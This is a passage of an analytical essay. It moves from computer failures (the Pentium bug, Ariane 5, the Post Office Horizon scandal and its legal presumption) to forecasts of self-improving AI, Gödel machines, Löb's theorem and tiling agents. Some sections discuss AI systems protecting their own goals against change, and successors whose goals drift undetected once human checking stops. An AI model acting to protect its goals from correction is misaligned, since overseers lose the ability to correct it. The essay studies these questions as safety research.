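The Pentium division error counts against even the weakest claim, that the machine executes its instructions exactly. A flawless program could divide two numbers and get the wrong answer. The designers had made a mistake much like a programming error and built it into the chip, so nothing had broken, as it would have in an ordinary hardware fault. Von Neumann's majority vote would not have caught the error, because three Pentiums would all have returned 1.333739. Nicely caught it because he had also run his calculation on computers with a different chip.

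### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded. To steer, the rocket used two inertial reference systems, which measured its movement. One was a backup, and both ran software from the Ariane 4.

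One function in that software aligned the unit before launch. On the Ariane 4, it kept running for a short time after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It served no purpose after lift-off on the Ariane 5, but the engineers left it in. The function calculated a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number stayed below this limit on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal velocity much faster, so the number exceeded the limit.

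When the conversion failed, the processor shut down, as its specification required. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, describes both units failing simultaneously. The backup was running identical software on nearly identical data, so it had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

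The backup would have been a sensible precaution against a hardware fault. The board criticised the project for concentrating on such random failures and for assuming that software was correct until it was shown to be faulty. It recommended assuming that software was faulty until it was shown to be correct.

The conversion was safe on the rocket for which engineers had written it, so this failure shows that whether a program is correct can depend on where it runs. The programmers had also followed their specification, which did not include the Ariane 5's trajectory. Some computer scientists hoped to prevent software failures by proving mathematically that programs meet their specifications, but such a proof could have succeeded here without saving the rocket. Three years earlier, Leveson and Turner had observed that most computer-related accidents come from such gaps in the requirements and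 that the Therac-25 was unusual because it had coding errors.

### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Sub-postmasters run many of these branches as independent businesses. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office expected them to repay the shortfall. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

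Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, a sub-postmistress in the Scottish village of Dalmellington was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. She pressed Enter again, and each press recorded another delivery. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, and because the branch had only £8,000, it showed a shortfall of £24,000. The subtraction was correct, as in the shopkeeper's case, but here the false entries came from the program rather than a typing mistake. Other faults duplicated or lost transfers within a branch. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

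A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. By then the courts had wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the remaining convictions.

A sub-postmaster who suspected the computer could offer a court little more than a denial. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults, and the Post Office's helpline told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Similarly, according to Leveson and Turner, the hospital physicist in Tyler said AECL had told him it knew of no other overdoses, although the company already knew of at least one earlier accident. In both cases, users might have suspected the machine sooner if they had known about each other.

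The failures of Horizon showed that a computer's record is not good evidence just because a computer produced it. The system could process millions of transactions correctly and still be wrong about a branch whose owner was on trial.

### A presumption in favour of the computer

The law made it harder to challenge Horizon. In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate.

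In 1997 the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from people entering wrong data. Most of Creative Computing's respondents had believed something similar. This view leaves out program errors that produce plausible but false figures from correct data.

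Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed under common law that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarizes this as "'the computer is always right', unless someone can show it is not."

To rebut the presumption, the defence only has to show that the software may not have been working correctly. The prosecution then has to prove that it was. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that this seldom helps because the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) adds that courts often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute.

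Section 69 might not have prevented the sub-postmasters' convictions, because courts did not always demand much proof under it. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. A Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon. Still, the prosecution would have had to address first whether Horizon was working properly, and a defence lawyer could have pressed that witness about known faults.

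Governments were slow to reconsider the presumption. In May 2022, a justice minister said there were no plans to review it, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence. The ministry proposed limiting any reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyser readings, although breathalysers use software to turn a measurement into a number.

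Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

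The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that about 90% of criminal cases involve some computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). Without the presumption, she said, prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of every device. In a rape case that depended on social media messages, they might need a statement from a foreign company that the British police could not compel to give one. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had already argued that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. Baroness Levitt said these comparisons needed more work.

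She promised instead that the government would ask the committee that writes the rules of criminal procedure to require fuller disclosure wherever computer-generated evidence might decide an issue. This would address the sub-postmasters' need for access to records of Horizon's faults, but it would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the UK Parliament now lists the bill as the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

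As of late 2026, reform appears to have gone no further than the promise of new court rules. The committee is independent of government, and the Starmer government, which issued the call for evidence, has ended. The Post Office has continued to defend convictions based on Capture, the faulty accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. In June 2026 it was still opposing an appeal, as Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*.

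### Did the machines only do as they were told?

A defender of computers could blame all these errors on people. Programmers wrote the Therac-25's timing code, engineers defined the Pentium's table wrongly and reused the Ariane 4's software, and the Post Office prosecuted people on the basis of bad accounts. Baroness Levitt reported that some respondents to the call for evidence made this argument about Horizon, attributing the wrongful convictions more to prosecutors withholding information than to computer faults. They were partly right, but the withheld information mattered because much of it concerned faults in the computer system.

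The reply successfully defends the claim of exact execution for the Therac-25 and the Ariane 5, whose processors carried out their instructions, including the Ariane 5's instruction to shut down. It mostly works for Horizon too. It works less well for the Pentium, which returned the wrong quotient when a correct program performed a division. A defender could say that the chip's circuits did exactly what their layout dictated, but a jammed typewriter also does what its parts dictate, and by that standard no machine could ever make a mistake.

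Even when the reply is right, it defends only the weakest form of the belief, that the processor follows its program. The operator in Tyler relied on the machine to deliver the dose on the screen, and the courts relied on Horizon's figures being true. A processor can follow its program without ensuring either.

Blaming human error can also direct suspicion at the wrong person. If investigators assume that the computer is sound, they will tend to blame whoever was using it, such as the sub-postmaster at the counter, rather than the people far away who made the mistakes. Or they will look for an outside cause, such as a heating pad.

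The defence also depends on a clear division between programmers, who make mistakes, and machines, which only carry out instructions. An AI that writes software is both a programmer and a machine. If a self-improving AI makes a mistake while designing its successor, the error is a machine's, even if the successor executes the faulty design perfectly.

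## Did early forecasts of self-improving AI assume flawless reasoning?

Most early forecasts of self-improving AI assumed that a machine could become much better than people at designing machines, which it could do while still making mistakes. The idea of nearly flawless reasoning entered the discussion when people began to ask how an AI could keep the same goals while rewriting itself many times.

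### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described machines that design better machines in a lecture for IBM in December 1958. The company issued it as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good thought that once somebody had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would clearly follow, he believed, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

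Good did not picture this machine as a system of formal logic. Much of the lecture was about perceptrons, simple neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn to tell squares from circles without anyone programming a definition of either. Good guessed that efficient AI would combine an ordinary computer with networks whose connections were partly random. The computer could do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks could do the rest.

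Good also defined learning in the lecture. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. He added a higher type of learning, which improves the method for changing the procedure, and further types above that. This already describes self-improvement, and the word "tends" allows for changes that turn out to be mistakes.

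*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the better-known version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it, and could design a machine better than itself. That machine would be a better designer still, and so on.

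The argument is incomplete even if no machine ever makes a mistake, because each improvement might be smaller than the one before. If every generation gained half as much as the last, the total gain would never reach twice the first gain.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and its instructors to teach it much as they would a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. He defined reasoning as logic plus probability. A rational agent would revise its probabilities as evidence came in and choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But it would also have to allow for the time and effort of handling information. Someone listening to speech, for example, reduces that effort by replacing each sound with a word and forgetting the sound. Good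 thought a machine that had to understand speech should often keep several candidate words, each with a probability, until the context showed which was right, which implies that its first guess could be wrong.

The 1965 paper does discuss reliability, as a way to save money. Neurons are not fully reliable, and Good thought the brain must partly make up for this with redundancy, as von Neumann's bundles of wires did. A machine with reliable parts might therefore need fewer operations than a brain. This point concerns hardware faults, and the intelligence explosion Good predicted does not depend on it.

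### Yudkowsky on programs and chain reactions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), came closer to the popular belief that machines are infallible reasoners. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) listed advantages that computer programs "definitely" have over people: they do not get bored by repetitive tasks, and they can carry out long, complicated ones without the errors people make when they are distracted or run out of short-term memory.

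He then warned that these advantages might not carry over to real AI. A real AI would run on a computer, but it would think at a much higher level than the individual instructions. He compared expecting it to behave like a typical program to expecting a human to behave like an amoeba. Language models have borne out the warning. Those that Sinha and colleagues tested made mistakes in long running totals, although the computers running them added correctly.

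Yudkowsky's case for rapid self-improvement rested on advantages other than flawless reasoning. An AI could add hardware, inspect and change its own workings, and run simple chains of thought far faster than neurons can fire. It might also have a sense for code comparable to human vision. Human programmers lack such a sense, which helps to explain why their programs break so easily. He compared them to blind painters who place one pixel at a time. He also estimated that the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, grew sixfold in human ancestors over about five million years. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would grow as much in 3.9 years.

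He also distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge helps people gain more knowledge but their brains stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, each gain also improves whatever produces the gains. Neither kind requires every change to succeed. One of his examples was the optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A skilled person working by hand might beat it on a short passage of code, but programmers leave nearly all such work to compilers because they are good enough and can work without a break.

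In a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out, but if k is 1.0006, the process can grow without limit.

Because k is the average number of successful improvements that each one leads to, it already accounts for failures. Suppose each successful improvement leads to two more attempts, and 45% of attempts fail. On average 1.1 of them succeed, so the process keeps growing. A machine that never failed but found only 0.9 new opportunities per improvement would stop after about ten improvements. This calculation assumes that the AI notices its failures and discards them. If a bad change damaged its ability to judge later changes,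 k could fall.

### The proof with ten billion steps

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky considered what happens if an AI makes a mistake while modifying itself. He pointed to chip engineers, who use formal proof to check their designs because they cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it. People guide the search for the proof, and a machine verifies every step. He argued that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps.

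This is nearly right. A person who misread one step in a million would misread about 10,000 steps in a proof of 10 billion, whereas a mechanical checker applies the same rules throughout. Other problems, such as a fault in the checker or a badly chosen specification, do not become more likely merely because the proof is longer, but they remain possible. A valid proof can still rest on a specification with a gap in it, like the Ariane 5's.

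At the time, programs could not find such proofs unaided because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. People could guide the search but could not be trusted to check the result. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might do both, inventing large changes to its own code and verifying them with extreme reliability. This was one way it might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many modifications.

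This proposal came closer than any other early forecast discussed here to assuming an infallible machine. Even so, it allows the AI that invents the changes to make mistakes, as long as the checker rejects them. The forecast of rapid self-improvement does not depend on the proposal, because an AI could also become more capable by testing its changes through trial and error. Nobody would then have the same assurance about what the AI would pursue afterwards.

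The proposal requires such high reliability because an AI can measure its abilities more easily than it can check its goals. A test will show whether a change has made the program slower, but a version with slightly altered goals may pass every test of ability and then use those goals to judge the next change. If nothing restores the original goals, these errors build up like independent errors in a long chain of reasoning. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 modifications, each modification can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of altering them unnoticed.

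The requirement is less strict if someone can correct the goals later. An AI might keep an older version of itself to examine its successors, or people might notice the change and reverse it. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, with his Gödel machine, and later researchers working on "tiling agents" instead looked for ways to prove a change worthwhile before making it.

### Omohundro's economic machines

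Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran a company that was trying to build self-improving software. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. Better algorithms would help a system with everything it did afterwards, so a system with almost any goal would have a reason to seek them.

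Omohundro used software failures as part of his case. He began a talk at Stanford in October 2007 with the loss of the Ariane 5, radiation overdoses that killed patients in Panama, and the 2003 blackout that cut off power to 50 million people in North America. He also recalled a piece of parallel code, about 30 lines long, that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined over six months before anyone found a timing fault in it. Failures of this kind gave other people reason to doubt computers, but Omohundro concluded that people should not write software at all. He thought a machine should take a precise specification and produce code that it could prove correct.

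Omohundro also argued that self-improvement would make a system more rational in the economist's sense. His standard example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It could drive in circles, using fuel and time without ending up better off by its own standards. That September, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he contrasted self-improvement with evolution, which removes only the weaknesses that matter in situations animals meet. He described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. A self-improving system, he said, would look for such weaknesses before anything exposed them.

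Omohundro described ideal reasoning as a limit that self-improving systems would approach. In a March 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that a system would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. He had told another audience in November 2007 that full rationality was unlikely in practice, and that the central practical question was how to get close to it with limited computing power. His rational agent could also be wrong about the world. It would act on its own probabilities, and it might discover that the laws of physics it believed in were mistaken.

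A fallible system could become more rational as long as it removed weaknesses faster than it introduced them, but keeping its goals would be harder. Omohundro argued that a system would think very carefully before modifying itself, because a subtle change in its goals could spoil its whole future by its present standards. Even a careful system can make such a change by mistake. Engineers, as Omohundro's own examples show, have every reason to avoid program errors and still make them.

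### Speed, copies and memory

By the 2010s, several authors had listed the advantages a digital mind would have over a human one. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon included faster communication, copying, editing, coordination among copies that share the same goals, and rationality. They argued that many kinds of machine could be much more rational than people, who abandon diets and put off tedious plans. A machine could meet that low standard and still fall far short of perfect rationality.

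In the same year Kaj Sotala published *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, which sorted the advantages into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and human handicaps. The handicaps included limited computing capacity, faulty rules of thumb and reasoning distorted by social motives. A machine without these handicaps might still have its own biases, such as the image classifier's bias towards identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

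The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list of advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014). It includes reliability, but mainly that of parts. Transistors are less error-prone than neurons, and machines do not tire after a few hours. The most striking advantage is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor at the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast.

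A machine can benefit greatly from speed even if it reasons no more accurately than a person. A machine that made as many mistakes per task as a human researcher but worked 1,000 times as fast would do a year's work in under nine hours. It would also make a year's worth of mistakes in that time, but it could then check its work for another nine hours.

Copying helps in a different way. Suppose each design an AI tries has only a 1% chance of being an improvement. If 1,000 copies each try one design and their chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The AI then needs a test good enough to pick out the successful design. But the chances may not be independent, because a thousand copies of an AI could all fail in the same way, as the Ariane 5's two units did.

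| Advantage | What it requires | What mistakes do to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Fast hardware | Use up some of the time gained |
| Copying | Enough hardware to run the copies | Spread to every copy |
| Memory | Reliable storage | Stay in the record until something corrects them |
| Redesign for greater ability | Tests that show which changes work | Waste effort if the tests catch them |
| Redesign with the same goals | Almost no unnoticed errors, or a way to reverse them | May affect every later version |

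Bostrom also offered a simple equation for the pace of self-improvement:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, its intelligence then grows exponentially. If half of the effort goes into failed designs that the AI discards, its intelligence takes twice as long to double, but the growth is still exponential. Rising recalcitrance is a more serious obstacle. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, however few mistakes the AI makes.

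### What the critics objected to

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and the best-known critic of the intelligence explosion, did not rely on machine error either. In 2008 he, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated the subject in a long series of blog posts. Hanson began by imagining a company that claimed to own tools so good at improving one another that the company would soon outgrow the rest of the economy, and he asked whether anyone should invest in it. In his next post, he discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped to use computer tools to build better ones. Engelbart's ideas were valuable, but his laboratory did not take over the computer industry.

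Hanson thought that progress comes from many innovations across the economy, which firms buy and copy from one another, so one project is unlikely to improve fast enough to leave everyone else behind. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post about Bostrom's book, he added that intelligence is a summary of many separate abilities, and that a single improvement is unlikely to raise them all. Both objections would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake.

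Yudkowsky replied that economic history is a poor guide because human brains hardly changed during it. A machine that improved its own equivalent of a brain would be doing something no company had done. He thought human evolution was a better precedent, since a fairly small difference between human and chimpanzee brains had enormous effects.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the disagreement as whether an AI that invests its thinking in becoming smarter would get large enough returns to keep the process going. His announcement of the work, *New report*, notes that brains grew over human evolution, which suggests that extra brain size was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring was improving. This makes continued returns more plausible, but evolution works differently from an engineer redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky called the question an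 open problem.

In *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed Omohundro's argument along with four other well-known predictions and judgements about AI. They accepted that an AI could develop the tendencies Omohundro described, but not that it very likely would. They gave people as a counterexample, since people do not maximise expected utility and many make little effort to become more rational.

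They doubted that a system would try to turn itself into a fully rational agent. As Omohundro had acknowledged, no real system can calculate the expected utility of every possible action. A system that could be exploited in theory might also lose very little in practice, just as most people avoid being cheated repeatedly. The change could also endanger the system's own goals. If it wrote them down as a precise utility function and left something out, its later versions might sacrifice whatever was missing. A system that knew it understood itself poorly might therefore decide not to modify itself.

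Omohundro had already partly answered the comparison with people by saying that they cannot redesign themselves at will. A person who wants to stop procrastinating, for example, has no code to edit. He had also said that a system would consider whether each weakness was worth removing. These replies make it more plausible that a fallible system would become somewhat more rational, but they do not show that it would risk a complete redesign. The criticism does more to weaken the prediction that all AI systems will end up with the same kind of mind than the prediction that they will become more capable.

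### Forecasting from measured speed-ups

Current forecasters can measure how much AI already helps with research, so they rely less on lists of what a digital mind could do in principle. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, expressed this help as a multiplier in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). A multiplier of 2 means a laboratory makes as much progress in one month as it would in two without AI.

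The multiplier depends heavily on the work AI cannot do. If AI makes 80% of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 28% of the original time, so the multiplier is about 3.6. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the multiplier would only be 5. Time spent finding and correcting the AI's mistakes also lowers the multiplier.

A widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025, the best model METR tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed tasks of about an hour at that success rate, but only about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Models now handle much longer tasks. Using a 50% threshold implies that a system that fails half the time is still useful, which makes sense if someone can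 tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

In another METR study from 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and could use AI tools on a random selection of them. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed they had been about 20% faster. Newer systems are far better than the early 2025 tools in the study, but the result is still a reason for caution about estimates based on what researchers say about their own productivity.

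In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

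An estimate of this kind does not need to assume that AI reasons without error, because it already includes the time researchers lose to the mistakes they notice. It is weaker evidence about what happens once people stop checking the work, when more mistakes may go unnoticed. A small change in a successor AI's goals might not slow the research at all, so it would not appear in the estimate.

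## Can a machine improve itself by proof alone?

A self-improving AI could avoid harmful changes by proving that each change was beneficial before making it. Researchers have described machines that would work this way, but nobody has built one that improves itself much. Useful proofs about complicated programs are hard to find, and a machine has difficulty proving that its own proofs are sound. The systems that rewrite their own code today rely on tests instead.

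### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides whether to rewrite. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may perform poorly, and a proof searcher, which searches for proofs that a particular rewrite would be worthwhile.

The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine and its situation. Some cover the hardware, such as an axiom that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others give the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. Typically this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

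u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. The axioms also assign a cost to computation, so time spent searching for proofs counts against the total.

The searcher runs many small programs that build proofs line by line. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, or record something the machine has observed about its own state. The searcher also holds a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. It stops when it proves a statement of this form:

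u(run the candidate now) > u(keep searching).

The machine runs the candidate only then. It does not need to calculate either utility exactly. Schmidhuber's example was a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to show that this change is worth the brief time it takes, even without knowing the exact benefit.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The option to keep searching includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine will not make a small improvement that rules out a large one. The same comparison applies to the machine's goals, so it can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according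 to the old one.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false, in which case its conclusion may be unreliable. If a Gödel machine ran on one of Intel's faulty Pentiums, with an axiom stating that the chip divides correctly, that axiom would be false but would not contradict the others. The machine could then validly prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber acknowledged that all physical hardware is prone to error and suggested a version that reasons about its own hardware in probabilities, so that no theorem would be certain.

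The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a useful proof in time. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-building programs and gives longer programs much smaller shares. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. A proof that this program could produce in one second might take more than 200 times the age of the universe to find. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was worthwhile. Because of Gödel's theorem, some improvements can't be proved worthwhile, and the machine would have to ignore them even with unlimited time.

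### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

A machine that replaces its own proof searcher has to rely on proofs it has not seen yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky had already suggested, by analogy with chip verification, that formal proof might keep an AI's goals stable. In the draft, he and Herreshoff examined what such an AI would have to prove.

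Suppose a parent machine takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action achieves the goal, and it can build a successor that follows the same rule. The parent can prove that the successor will act only when T proves that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the parent must also conclude that those actions will achieve the goal, which requires the principle that whatever T proves is true.

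A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and T ⊢ φ for the fact that T does prove it. For any T that includes basic arithmetic:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" can already prove φ. A system that trusted all its own proofs would accept "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and would therefore prove the false statement 0 = 1.

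The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The proof assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, and L then gives it φ. T can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. T can therefore prove □L, and step 2 gives it φ.

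The parent can therefore infer "the action is good" from "T proves the action is good" only for actions it could already prove good by itself. It would have to examine every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

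One response is to give the parent a stronger system. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. A parent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only a descendant with a weaker system. A parent that starts with ten added layers of trust can have ten generations of descendants. Starting with infinitely many layers does not help, because the first successor must get a definite, smaller stock of layers, and any series of such reductions ends after finitely many steps. Each weaker system also proves fewer theorems, so later generations lose some mathematical ability.

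Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to keep every generation on the same system. They added a symbol, k, that stands for some whole number, but gave the system no information about which one. They also added a weakened principle of trust:

if k > 0 and the system proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1) is true.

If k is above zero and the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. This principle is enough for the parent to approve the successor, and it does not lead to a contradiction. It requires nothing when k is 0, and if it holds for one value of k, it also holds for the next. Someone outside the system can therefore choose k as large as they like and conclude that the chain is safe for that many steps.

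The system never determines how large k is, and it is unclear what it would mean for a real AI to believe such a principle. Another construction works only because the agent's mathematics proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. Both constructions show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither is a plausible design for an AI's beliefs.

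More recent work tries to avoid the obstacle by weakening what must be proved. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggested that a parent could prove that proofs of safety will exist later, without proving safety itself. A person who trusts the proof system can then infer safety, although the parent cannot. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that formal arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a different sense from the one Gödel ruled out, so there is no logical barrier to a machine that verifies its own derivations. That may help a machine check proofs it already has, but it is less clear that it helps a parent, which must approve its successor before the successor has proved anything.

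### Does a safe AI need proofs?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff warned that their setting was artificial. They used first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", which suits few real environments outside a computer chip. Engineers work hard to make every bit in a chip either 0 or 1, but a kitchen or a stock market has no such definite states.

Some machine learning researchers doubted the whole approach. In an online discussion of the work, a graduate student questioned whether an AI would need to, or could, prove that its self-modifications were safe. The student also thought that mathematical logic obscured the issues, that any learning program already modifies itself, and that the important problems would probably be solved as a by-product of more fundamental research. Another participant agreed that an AI would seldom prove anything interesting in its ordinary thinking, but defended logic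 as the most expressive language available for a first attempt.

Yudkowsky replied that the aim was to make a billion successive modifications without a significant independent chance of disaster at each one. Small independent risks build up over so many modifications, as errors do in a long chain of reasoning. But if a billion proofs share the same axioms, and there is a 1% chance that those axioms are wrong, the chance that they mislead the AI is still only about 1%. Yudkowsky thought proof was an obvious place to start, though the eventual solution might prevent risk from building up in a similar way without using theorems at all.

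This reply explains why somebody would want proofs, but not why only proofs would work. Another participant pointed out that the chance of failure could also fall quickly from one modification to the next. Chances of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%, however many modifications there are. But it is hard to explain why the chances would fall so fast. Testing alone seems unlikely to ensure this, because test results are reliable only when new situations resemble the tested ones, and a self-improving AI would keep encountering unfamiliar ones.

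### Reasoning with uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that relies only on proof has no basis for judging a statement until it has proved or disproved it. People usually have some opinion before then. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the digit follows logically from the definition of π. An ideal reasoner would already know the digit and would give the statement a probability of 0 or 1.

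In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a theory of such uncertainty, called logical induction. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that the theory changes a traditional argument for the laws of probability. If someone's probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the person will accept and is certain to lose money on overall. But the argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the person's beliefs. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can exploit the reasoner indefinitely.

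The theory treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays £1 if the statement is true, so a price of 60p corresponds to a probability of 60%. The traders are reasonably fast programs. The reasoner keeps adjusting its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a fast program can generate an endless list of theorems, and the reasoner prices each one at 60p. A trader could buy them all and gain 40p on each. To prevent this, the reasoner must learn to price the theorems close to £1 before it has proved each one.

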